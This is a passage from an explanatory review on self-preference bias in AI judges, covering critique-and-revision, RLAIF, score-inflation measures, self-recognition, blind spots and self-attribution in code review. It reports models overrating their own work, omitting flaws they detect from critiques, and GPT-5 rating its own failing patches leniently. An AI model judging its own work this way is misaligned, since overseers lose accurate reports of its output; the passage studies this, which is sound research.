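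Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested critique and revision without any training. They took four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, removed the models' tendency to refuse, and gave them 90 harmful requests. Revision made the answers of the two Llama-based models much safer. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to notice that their answers were harmful, and some of their critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful advice.

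This more likely shows that the modified models judge badly in some formats than that they are lenient toward their own work. Leniency seems plausible because both models still scored fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety. Qwen-2.5, for example, got 82.1% on questions about illegal activities, compared with 89.8% before the modification. But the same model almost always answered "no" when asked whether actions in a separate ethics test were wrong, and its score there fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing. Those actions weren't its own. The critique prompt also presented the answer as a text to analyze, without saying who had written it. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise attributes poor self-audits in weaker models to limited ability to follow instructions.

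### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't state

A critique can also miss a flaw that the model can detect. Saunders and colleagues measured this by comparing two ways of using a model to choose between two of its own answers. In the first, the model gives the probability that each answer contains a flaw, and the researchers take the answer with the lower probability. In the second, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person rates how serious the stated flaw is, and the researchers take the answer with the less serious flaw. If the first method picks better answers, the model's probabilities contain information that its critiques leave out.

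The verdicts did better on summaries and on logic puzzles in which the model has to make every clause of a formula true, while the critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the verdicts' lead was roughly the same at every model size, so larger models didn't close the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them. The verdicts led even though a person threw out invalid criticisms, which gave the critiques an advantage. The researchers mention that the model may instead recognize the writing style of a labeler whose summaries tend to have more faults, and so lower its verdict without having found any particular flaw.

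This is a different failure from self-favoring bias. The model correctly judges its own answer to be worse, but its written critique omits the reason. A developer who read only the critiques could wrongly conclude that the model overrates its answer. The experiment used only each model's own answers, so it can't show whether the model would explain more of the flaws in someone else's. In Constitutional AI, a flaw missing from the critique may survive into the revision, but the second stage uses the judge's probabilities and doesn't depend on a written explanation.

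In another test, a model's critiques of its own summaries made people judge the summaries more harshly. Human labelers found something to criticize in 54% of the summaries without the critiques and 78% with them, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The model had to write a critique even of a perfect answer, much as the wifi instruction presupposes harm. This requirement left little room for a favorable verdict, even if the model would have given the summary a high overall score.

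### When the labeler and the learner are the same model

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), at Google, compared human and AI labels with everything else held equal, which Bai and colleagues hadn't done. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general name for training in which a model's preferences replace human ones. They trained a small model, PaLM 2 XS, on preferences between pairs of answers. The labels came either from people or from PaLM 2 L, a much larger model that compared the same pairs in both orders to cancel any preference for position. Human evaluators then compared the trained models with the small model as it was before reinforcement learning.

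| Source of the training signal | Preferred to the starting model, summaries | Preferred to the starting model, helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73% | 64% |
| Labels from the large model | 71% | 63% |
| Labels from a model of the same size | 68% | Not tested |
| Direct scores from a model of the same size | 74% | 66% |

The differences between human labels and the large model's labels could be due to chance. On the harmless dialogue task, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 64% before either kind of training.

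The small labeler agreed with human preferences between summaries 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large one. Yet the model trained on the small labeler's labels did almost as well as the one trained on the large labeler's, and the three-point difference could be chance (p = 0.07). The small model was labeling answers from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected, rather than its own, so this doesn't test self-favoring bias.

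The direct version is closer to a self-rewarding loop. The labeler scores each new answer from 1 to 10 as the model in training writes it, and the score is the reward. For helpful dialogue, the labeler and the starting model had identical weights, so the model at first learned from its own grades of its typical output. Evaluators preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time, so the model's judgments of its own answers contained enough information to improve them by human standards.

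The result doesn't rule out score inflation. Lee and colleagues subtract an estimate of the expected reward during training, so uniform inflation would largely cancel out, as in Kimi K2's training, and could go unnoticed. They report agreement between AI and human preferences on the existing datasets, but don't compare the labeler's scores for its own answers with human scores. The labeler also stayed frozen during training, so the experiment can't show whether a bias would grow if each trained model became the next labeler.

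Lee and colleagues warn that a labeler's biases can pass into its preferences and that training may amplify them. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias" and human feedback as the opposite. Collecting more labels averages out random disagreement between people, but it does not remove a model's consistent preference for one feature.

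### AI feedback in current training

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback spread from preference labels to evaluation and then to rewards based on written rubrics for tasks without checkable answers. Kimi K2's critic provides rewards of this last kind. Developers outside Anthropic have also adopted written principles. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the Swiss AI Initiative aligned its model Apertus with principles based on Swiss constitutional values.

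Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on January 21, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude still uses the principles to critique and revise its own responses during training. Anthropic says Claude also uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses and responses that fit the document's values. Future versions of Claude can learn from this data (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*).

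This use of rankings could be closer to a self-rewarding loop than the 2022 method was. If one version of Claude ranks answers, and the next version learns from those rankings and then ranks answers itself, a preference for Claude's usual style could persist across versions. The strength of this effect would depend on whether the ranking model also wrote the answers, and on how much human or other outside evidence corrects the rankings.

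Models now also help write the standard. In 2022 the researchers wrote all 16 principles, but *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. A model's preferences could therefore influence the standard as well as the judgments, although the author list doesn't show how much the models contributed or whether their suggestions favored answers like their own.

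## Telling real favoritism from mistaken judgment

A training loop can pass on a model's preference for its own work only if the model has one, which is hard to establish because poor judgment can look like favoritism. Researchers have proposed several measures to separate the two, but they sometimes give conflicting results for the same model.

### Measuring score inflation

Score inflation is an average of differences:

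inflation = average of (self-score − external score)

Suppose a model gives three of its own summaries a 9, an 8 and a 7, and readers give them a 6, an 8 and a 4. The differences are 3, 0 and 3, so the model overrates its own summaries by an average of 2 points. If it also overrates other writers' summaries by 1.5 points, only the remaining half point is specific to its own work.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading raw scores can be. Eight current models answered 620 clinical questions from practicing physicians. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. An answer's external score was the average it received from the seven models that did not write it.

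OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, so its inflation is negative by the formula. But it also ranked its own answers above 93.7% of the competing answers, and 2.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked them. A judge that scores all answers strictly can still favor its own. Comparing ranks reveals this because ranks don't depend on how strictly a judge uses the scale. By rank, all eight judges favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions.

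### Splitting self-preference into two parts

For a judge that compares two answers, the basic measure is:

bias = (how often the judge votes for its own answer) − (how often its own answer is really better)

Something outside the judge has to determine which answer is really better, such as a test, a reference answer, a person or an unrelated model. Roytburg and colleagues split this measure into two parts. Let *a* be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. Let *m* be how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better, and *u* how often it does so when that answer is worse. Then:

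votes for own answer = a × m + (1 − a) × u

Subtracting *a* and rearranging gives:

bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − m)

The first term is unearned credit, meaning votes for the judge's own answer when that answer is worse. The second is unrecognized merit, meaning votes against the judge's own answer when that answer is better.

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 40% of comparisons, and the judge votes for it 90% of the time when it is better and 35% of the time when it is worse. The unearned credit is 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21, the unrecognized merit is 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04, and the bias is the difference, 0.17. This equals the 57% of comparisons in which the judge votes for its own answer minus the 40% in which that answer is better.

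The two parts can cancel each other out. A judge with *a* = 0.5, *m* = 0.7 and *u* = 0.3 has a bias of zero even though 30% of its verdicts are wrong. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on *u*, the rate at which a judge votes for its own worse answers.

### How a poor judge can look biased

Suppose a judge picks answers by flipping a coin, so it doesn't favor its own. Both *m* and *u* are 0.5, and the formula reduces to 0.5 − *a*. If the judge's own answers are better in only 20% of comparisons, the formula gives a bias of 0.30 toward them. If they are better in 80%, it gives −0.30, a bias against them.

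Looking only at *u* doesn't solve the problem. A model that gets an algebra question wrong often lacks the skill to solve it, and probably also the skill to see that another answer is right. When it compares the two answers, it may guess, and so vote for its own wrong answer about half the time. Researchers are therefore looking for favoritism on the questions the model is least able to judge.

Weak judges can also distort an average over many models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges initially seemed to rate their own selections higher than those of other models. Part of the gap came from two of the ten judges, which were poor at telling good selections from bad ones and gave inflated ratings, and the rest came from real differences in quality. After adjusting for both, no significant self-preference remained, although the judges varied considerably.

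A poor judge can also look unbiased. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, showed 20 models pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, in both orders. They measured bias as how often a judge chose its own answer both times, minus how often it chose a given answer both times when other models had written the pair. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, had a bias of almost exactly zero. But it chose its own answer both times in only 0.7% of cases, and other models' answers equally rarely, so its choice depended almost entirely on the order. Yang and colleagues therefore also check whether a judge can pick the better of two clearly unequal answers.

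Of the 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three had no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42%.

The subtraction removes the effect of order, but it probably doesn't remove a judge's preference for certain kinds of answers. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will choose its own more often than the baseline, which averages over answers by other models. A judge that prefers long answers but writes short ones will seem to disfavor itself.

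### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues control for poor judgment by giving the judge an equally difficult comparison that doesn't include its own work. They start with a question on which the judge's answer was worse than another model's reference answer. They then find a third model whose answer to the same question was also worse than the reference, and have the judge compare that answer with the reference.

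excess = (votes for own worse answer) − (votes for the substitute)

In the example above, the judge voted for its own worse answer 35% of the time. Suppose it votes for the substitute 30% of the time. The judge then makes most of these mistakes even when it has no answer of its own to favor. Only the difference of 0.05 counts toward favoritism, so the unearned credit that can be attributed to it falls from 0.21 to 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03.

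The researchers applied this control to four earlier experiments, using 16 models and nine datasets:

- mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check the answers
- everyday requests, translations and questions that test truthfulness, where three unrelated models voted on which answer was better
- the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' study, with GPT-5 deciding which summary was better
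- reading-comprehension questions with known answers

The next table shows the results for the checkable tasks, with the excess in percentage points. A negative number means the judge voted for the substitute more often than for its own answer.

| Judge | Votes for own wrong answer, MMLU | Excess, MMLU (knowledge) | Excess, MATH (mathematics) | Excess, MBPP+ (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
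| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 | 20.0 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | −12.6 | −5.1 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 0.3 | −4.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.8% | 7.3 | −2.1 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 | −3.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9% | −5.9 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
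| Gemma 2 27B | 43.2% | 0.9 | 1.4 | 8.4 |

Larger models tend to show bias beyond what poor judgment explains. On MMLU this excess rises with every step up in size among the Qwen models, and it is larger in the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models than in the two small ones. Poor judgment almost fully explains the raw rates of Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, which looked alarming. Large models make fewer mistakes, though, so there are fewer cases to measure, and the figure of 20.0 for Qwen 2.5 72B on MATH comes from only 20 examples.

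Roytburg and colleagues also tried stricter substitutes. In one check they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning differed. In another they used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Qwen 2.5 72B still had an excess of about 8 points in both checks, averaged over the three checkable tasks. The first check is more informative, because a judge that was only mistaken about the answer should favor both versions equally. Something about how the model writes or reasons seems to make it choose its own responses more often.

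The judges were about as uncertain when judging the substitutes as when judging themselves. Across models and datasets, the two uncertainty measures had a correlation of 0.85. This fits the view that hard questions, rather than the presence of the judge's own answer, cause most doubtful votes.

### What the 89.6% figure means

The introduction attributes the paper's best-known number, 89.6%, to the judges' uncertainty, and the detailed results support this, although the abstract seems to connect the number with the self-preference that survives the control. For each model and dataset, Roytburg and colleagues calculate how much the vote rate falls when they subtract the substitute's rate. In the example, it falls from 35% to 5%, a reduction of 86%. The average reduction over the 50 results outside the news summaries is 89.6%, so 10.4% of the original rate remains.

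The average excess across those 50 results is only about 5 percentage points, but individual results range from −12.6 to 23.3. Of all 54 results, 28 still show a statistically significant preference for the judge's own answers, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that 90% of models are fair. The original rate also measured more than bias, since a judge that guesses on every question would start at 50%.

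The four results for news summaries would raise the average reduction to 93.5%, but they are the hardest to interpret. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for the substitutes 18 to 23 points more often than for their own summaries, possibly because the substitutes were better. The matching ensures that both summaries lost to the reference, but not that they lost by the same amount, and one of GPT-3.5's substitutes came from the newer Llama 3.1 8B. These results cast doubt on the earlier evidence from raw vote rates, but they don't show that the two GPT models are biased against themselves.

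Most of these judges are now old. Ansari and colleagues tested newer ones without using substitutes, but their rankings allow a rough check for guessing. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol put its own answers at about 1.7, while the other judges put them at about 4.7, a gap that guessing can't explain. Guessing could explain why Qwen 3.8 27B put its own answers at about 6.7 when the others put them at 7.0, because even occasional guessing moves a nearly last-place answer toward the middle.

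### Judges that look at images

Similar measurements now exist for multimodal models, which take images as well as text. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 of these models write one-sentence captions for 4,500 photographs. Every model then scored every caption twice, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without, for a total of about 1.3 million scores.

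To separate quality from preference, the researchers put the average scores in a grid, with one row for each writer and one column for each judge. They first rescaled each column so that strict and generous judges had the same average and spread. They then rescaled each row in the same way to remove differences in writers' overall quality. Each resulting score measures how far a judge's rating of a writer differs from the other judges' ratings, in standard deviations.

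All 12 judges rated their own captions above the average rating for that writer, both with and without the human captions. With the human captions, InternVL2.5-8B had the highest result, 3.02, close to the maximum of about 3.3 possible with 12 judges. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o had the lowest, 0.49 and 0.55. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to its own caption, which mistook wood for beehives and described a beekeeper who wasn't in the photograph. Most of the other judges scored that caption below their own averages.

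The rescaled numbers measure how unusual a judge's opinion is, but not how large the bias is in points. If the other 11 judges agree closely, a small difference can produce a large rescaled number. The control also works only on average, and it doesn't test whether a judge is too weak to see a caption's errors. The study covers only captions, so the results may not hold for other tasks with images.

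Koyama and colleagues also found preferences between related models. The four models built on Qwen gave one another 12 ratings, nine of them above average. LLaVA-1.5 favored two later models whose developers had reused parts of its training data or design. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) compared three models and reports that multimodal judges tend to give their own responses higher average scores. This is weaker evidence, because higher average scores could also mean that the responses were better.

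### Judges that use checklists

Many developers now replace overall scores with rubrics of yes-or-no criteria. A judge that only has to decide whether an answer contains a comma should have little room for favoritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 judges on two sets of tasks where a program can verify each criterion. IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench runs code against tests.

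They measure bias as a ratio:

ratio = (how often the judge wrongly passes its own failures) ÷ (how often it wrongly passes unrelated models' failures)

If a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with everyone has a ratio of 1.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most of these ratios were so close to 1 that chance could explain the difference. On LiveCodeBench, eight judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest, about 20, even though it was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A ratio can be large when both rates are small, so this doesn't mean that GPT-5 passed most of its own broken code.

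Pombal and colleagues considered the possibility that a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. They grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges were right about them and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and fell to zero in the easiest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio stayed above 1 in all four groups. Difficulty explains more of the apparent bias of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Its ratio fell from about 6 to 1.1 in the hardest group, and its results in the two hardest groups were consistent with no bias.

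The researchers then tested the judges on HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with human-written grading criteria, some of which are subjective. The external score was a majority vote of five judge models. Six of the 12 judges were clearly more lenient with their own answers than with unrelated models' answers, and four were clearly less lenient. GPT-5 rated itself about 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than its general leniency would predict, enough to change the order of closely matched models. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by almost 11 points. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more prone to the bias than criteria about accuracy.

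Rubrics reduced the bias compared with asking a judge to choose between two answers, but they did no better than asking it for a single score.

### Which external scores to trust

Every measure in this section depends on an external score, and a bad score can make a fair model look biased or hide a real bias. Tests and reference answers are the most trustworthy scores where they exist. Running tests on code gives the same result each time, and the result doesn't depend on whether the code matches a particular model's style. But tests and reference answers cover only checkable criteria, and a model could judge those fairly while favoring itself on everything else.

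For open-ended work, the best available external score is the judgment of several people who don't know which model wrote each answer. People disagree, so one rater isn't enough. When Yang and colleagues had three experts group 1,000 answers by quality, the experts' agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers estimate that three human ratings for each of the 2,000 answers in their study would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, while two judge models cost $77.81.

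Many studies use other models as the external scorers instead. A model from an unrelated family isn't scoring its own answers, but it may share the judge's preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favor models that behave similarly to them, even when they come from different families. In Roytburg and colleagues' study, the three unrelated models agreed with one another fairly well, at 0.60 to 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They could have agreed because they were all accurate or because they made the same mistakes.

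In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher. If all the judges overvalue length, comparing them with one another can't reveal it.

A panel of models that includes the judge's relatives can share some of the judge's bias and make it look smaller than it is. Pombal and colleagues point out that their five-model panel has this problem because it represents every model family in the study. Ansari and colleagues' method slightly overstates bias, because each outside judge also moves its own answer up its list, which pushes the other answers down and makes the models that wrote them look more biased. This accounts for roughly 0.15 of the average 1.22 positions.

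A sample of human ratings can show whether the models' scores are good enough to use. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose close cases and compared their automatic labels of which answers were equally good with experts' groupings. The two matched 79.8% of the time. Ansari and colleagues have not finished a similar check by physicians who don't know which model wrote each answer. Their results therefore show that GPT-5.6 Sol rates its own medical answers far higher than the other models do, but some of those higher ratings may be correct.

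## Why a model rates its own work more highly

Some self-favoring bias remains after researchers control for poor judgment, so hard questions can't be the whole explanation. Researchers have proposed four main causes. The judge may give familiar text higher scores, recognize its own writing, miss mistakes for the same reason it made them, or be more lenient toward text that appears as its own turn in the conversation. These causes would have different effects if another model wrote the text, or if the same text appeared elsewhere in the conversation.

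| Proposed cause | What raises the score | Does another model's text get the same benefit? | Does moving the text change its score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | The judge finds the text predictable | Yes, if it is equally predictable | No |
| Recognition | The text shows signs of the judge's authorship | No, unless the judge mistakes it for its own | Only if the new place reveals the author |
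| Shared blind spots | The judge can't see the text's errors | Yes, if it has the same errors | No |
| Position | The text sits in the judge's own turn | Yes, if it sits there too | Yes |

### Familiar text

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a particular model. The model reads the text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Then:

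perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token))

A text's perplexity is lower when the model gives its tokens higher probabilities. It is 2 if every token gets a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token gets 0.1. A model writes by choosing tokens it gives a high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. A judge that scores low-perplexity text higher will therefore favor its own answers, even if it isn't told who wrote them.

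Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared two models' answers to the same request. They first measured self-preference in eight models, using people's choices as the external evidence:

bias = (how often the judge agrees with people who preferred its answer) − (how often it agrees with people who preferred the other answer)

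GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference between these rates is its bias, 0.52. A judge that chose at random would score zero, because it would agree half the time in both cases. But people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so a judge that leaned toward the usual winner in every close case would get a positive score even if it did not favor itself. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two open models from 2023, also had a clear bias. The other five models scored near zero, three of them slightly below it.

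In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 just gave a list, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the objects around the user. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 rated its own higher. Neither answer was wrong, so the choice between them depended on style.

To test whether perplexity influenced such verdicts, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the answer pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often the judge and the human raters chose the first answer in each group. The human rate matters because a garbled answer is both surprising and bad, so even a fair judge should somewhat prefer predictable text. Five of the six models whose probabilities were available tended to choose the less surprising answer, and four did so more strongly than people. Several Llama models that had written none of the answers also favored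 low-perplexity answers more than people did.

The researchers separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. This is the best evidence that familiarity explains the bias, because authorship had almost no additional effect on these judges once predictability was accounted for.

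The evidence that familiarity explains self-preference is weaker for the strongest models. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had the largest bias, or from GPT-3.5. They suggest that GPT-4 may judge close cases by how well an answer follows GPT-4's own policies, such as stating its limitations first, which would favor its style without depending directly on perplexity. Familiarity also doesn't always produce self-preference. Vicuna-7B and the Open Assistant model both favored low-perplexity text more than people did, but their measured bias toward their own answers was close to zero.

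*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested for self-preference with a task designed to remove style completely. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a supplied list of 200 sentences, such as descriptions of events and characters. The judges then rated each set as the basis for a story. A simple classifier could identify the model behind a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but the judges showed no significant self-preference after the adjustments described earlier.

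The researchers argue that a judge should find its own choices the most familiar, so familiarity should have produced a preference here. But they didn't measure perplexity, and the judge saw the same ready-made sentences, in random order, whoever had chosen them. The result casts doubt on a general preference for one's own ideas but has little bearing on the preference for one's own wording that Wataoka and colleagues measured.

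### Recognizing one's own text

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. They gave each judge the same pairs of news summaries a second time and asked which summary it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time when the other summary came from a person, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. Llama 2 could pick out its own summary only when a person had written the other one.

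Models were worse at recognizing their own summaries when shown one summary at a time. Only GPT-4 could distinguish authors to any useful degree, and it usually denied having written a summary even when it had. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to claim summaries that weren't theirs. A model can therefore have some information about authorship and still answer badly when asked directly.

To test whether recognizing its own work makes a model prefer it, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, then measured how strongly the models preferred them. After training on 500 news articles, both models reached more than 90% accuracy. The better a model became at recognizing its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear. This also held when the researchers trained on one collection of news articles and tested on another.

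They then checked two other explanations. Better summaries did not explain the stronger preference, because judges chose the retrained models' summaries over the originals only 46% of the time on average. To test whether any extra training would change the judges, the researchers trained some copies of the models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and other copies to answer "1" every time or at random. The results for these copies fell on the same line.

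Panickssery and colleagues take the second check as support for their hypothesis, but it doesn't establish the direction of causation. A copy that always answers "1" gets 50% on both questions when the summaries are shown in both orders. A copy trained to pick the longer summary may do so whether the question is about authorship or quality. Either copy could fall on the line without recognizing its own summaries. The researchers say their experiments support the hypothesis but don't fully validate it.

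Comparisons within a single model are less clear than the straight line suggests. In every version the researchers tested, the model's confidence that it wrote a summary correlated positively with its confidence that the summary was better, but more recognition training didn't reliably strengthen the correlation. Llama 2's correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.58 on one set of articles after the full training.

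The researchers also stated the source of each summary in the prompt, sometimes with the labels swapped. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their choices and preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The labels made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

Recognition and familiarity are hard to separate because a judge may recognize its text by how predictable it is. Many programs that detect machine-written text use perplexity, a measure of that predictability. Panickssery and colleagues similarly note that if a model identifies its summaries by their length, a preference for that length is part of the recognition and can't be ruled out as a separate cause. Wataoka and colleagues found that authorship made little difference at equal perplexity, but they tested small, older models that may have been poor at recognizing their own text.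 Repeating the experiment on a model that does this reliably would be much more informative.

Other studies don't find the link consistently. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) tested a larger and more varied group of models and found no general self-preference. It suggests that the difference in results may come from the summarization task, the short, structured summaries, the small number of models or the particular versions that Panickssery and colleagues used. Panickssery and colleagues also cite an experiment with short fables in which GPT-3.5 recognized its own writing better than GPT-4, which was right less than half the time. Self-recognition therefore seems to depend heavily on the task, and results about news summaries may not apply to code or conversation.

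### Mistakes that the judge can't see

A model may also overrate its work because whatever caused an error prevents it from noticing the error. Suppose an article reports that a deputy mayor resigned, and a model summarizes it as "the mayor resigned" because it misread the sentence. If it misreads the sentence the same way when grading, it will give the summary full marks. This would inflate the self-score without any favoritism, because the model would be equally lenient with another model that made the same mistake.

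A model may miss the same mistakes when judging that it makes when writing, which could explain some of the apparent favoritism in the previous section. Different models make different mistakes, so such a judge will pass its own broken code more often than other models' broken code. But this can't explain why Qwen 2.5 72B still preferred its own answers to other models' answers that reached the same wrong result.

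Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, designed a test of whether a model that misses an error lacks the knowledge to correct it. He took wrong answers and showed each one to a model in two ways. In the external version, the wrong answer was part of the user's message. In the internal version, the identical answer appeared at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The measure is:

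blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an internal error ÷ accuracy after an external error)

Accuracy here means the share of cases in which the model reaches the correct answer despite the error. If accuracy is 80% after an external error and 20% after an internal one, the blind spot is 75%. If the model failed only because it lacked the knowledge, it would fail equally often in both versions and the blind spot would be zero.

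The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On school math problems, accuracy averaged 88% when the error came from the user and 18% when it was in the model's own output. Most of these failures can't come from missing knowledge, since the models corrected the same errors when the user supplied them.

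Tsui traces the gap to training data. The examples that developers use to teach a model to answer requests almost never contain a mistake followed by a correction. In the datasets he checked for ordinary assistants, the typical example contained none of the words that usually start a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets for training models to reason, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of the gap, so the models could correct themselves but rarely started to. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its gap by 76%.

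Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models. As a model reads, each layer of its network represents the text as a long list of numbers. He averaged the difference between these numbers for internal and external errors, then subtracted it while the model was processing an internal error. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the school math problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Accuracy after external errors was 65.2%, so the subtraction closed only part of the gap. The word "Wait" and the subtraction seemed to work nearly independently.

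These results are only indirect evidence of how models judge their own work, because the models never gave a score. They continued a reply, and a reply that already contains an answer usually ends there. In the external version, the user's message contains a question and a doubtful answer, which calls for some response. The experiment shows that models strongly tend not to revisit their own answers, but it remains unclear whether they also judge those answers favorably.

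Tsui also supplied the mistakes himself, and for most models their own errors are more relevant. He tested this by collecting errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showing each model its own errors in a user's message. The models reached the correct answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to correct. The remaining 90% or so fit the idea of a shared blind spot but don't prove it, because a model could notice that an answer is wrong and still be unable to find the right one.

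The two sets of results suggest that shared blind spots account for a large part of the errors that small models leave uncorrected, particularly on problems they can't solve at all. On problems they can solve, where the error appears matters more.

### The same text in the model's own turn

Khullar and colleagues measured how position affects a model's ratings. They liken the resulting self-attribution bias to commitment and choice-supportive biases in people. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and asked for ratings of the same action in three formats:

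- **Fresh context.** The action appears in a user's message in a new conversation, usually without a stated author.
- **Same turn.** The model produces the action and rates it in one reply.
- **Previous turn.** The action appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

They also varied who had actually produced the action. In on-policy tests, the model judged its own output. In off-policy tests, it judged a fixed example from another source, which the researchers could insert into the model's turn as if the model had written it.

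The clearest results come from code, because a program can check it. The models wrote patches for real software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, then rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The researchers ran each patch against the project's tests and measured how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones.

Their measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge gets 1, and a judge that guesses gets 0.5. Suppose three passing patches have ratings of 9, 7 and 7, and three failing patches have 5, 4 and 3. Every passing patch is rated above every failing one, so the AUROC is 1. If the judge adds a point to every rating, the order and the AUROC stay the same. But if it raises only the failing patch with a 5 to an 8, that patch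 is now rated above two passing ones. Seven of the nine comparisons between a passing and a failing patch are then right, and the AUROC falls to 0.78.

| Who judged GPT-5's patches | Fresh context | Same turn | Previous turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not reported separately | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, about 1% of the comparisons were wrong. This rose to 11% when it rated them in the same turn it wrote them, and to 8% in the next turn. Ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones, so GPT-5 was most lenient on the patches where a warning would have been most useful. A uniform increase would have been much less serious, because a developer could correct for it by raising the approval threshold.

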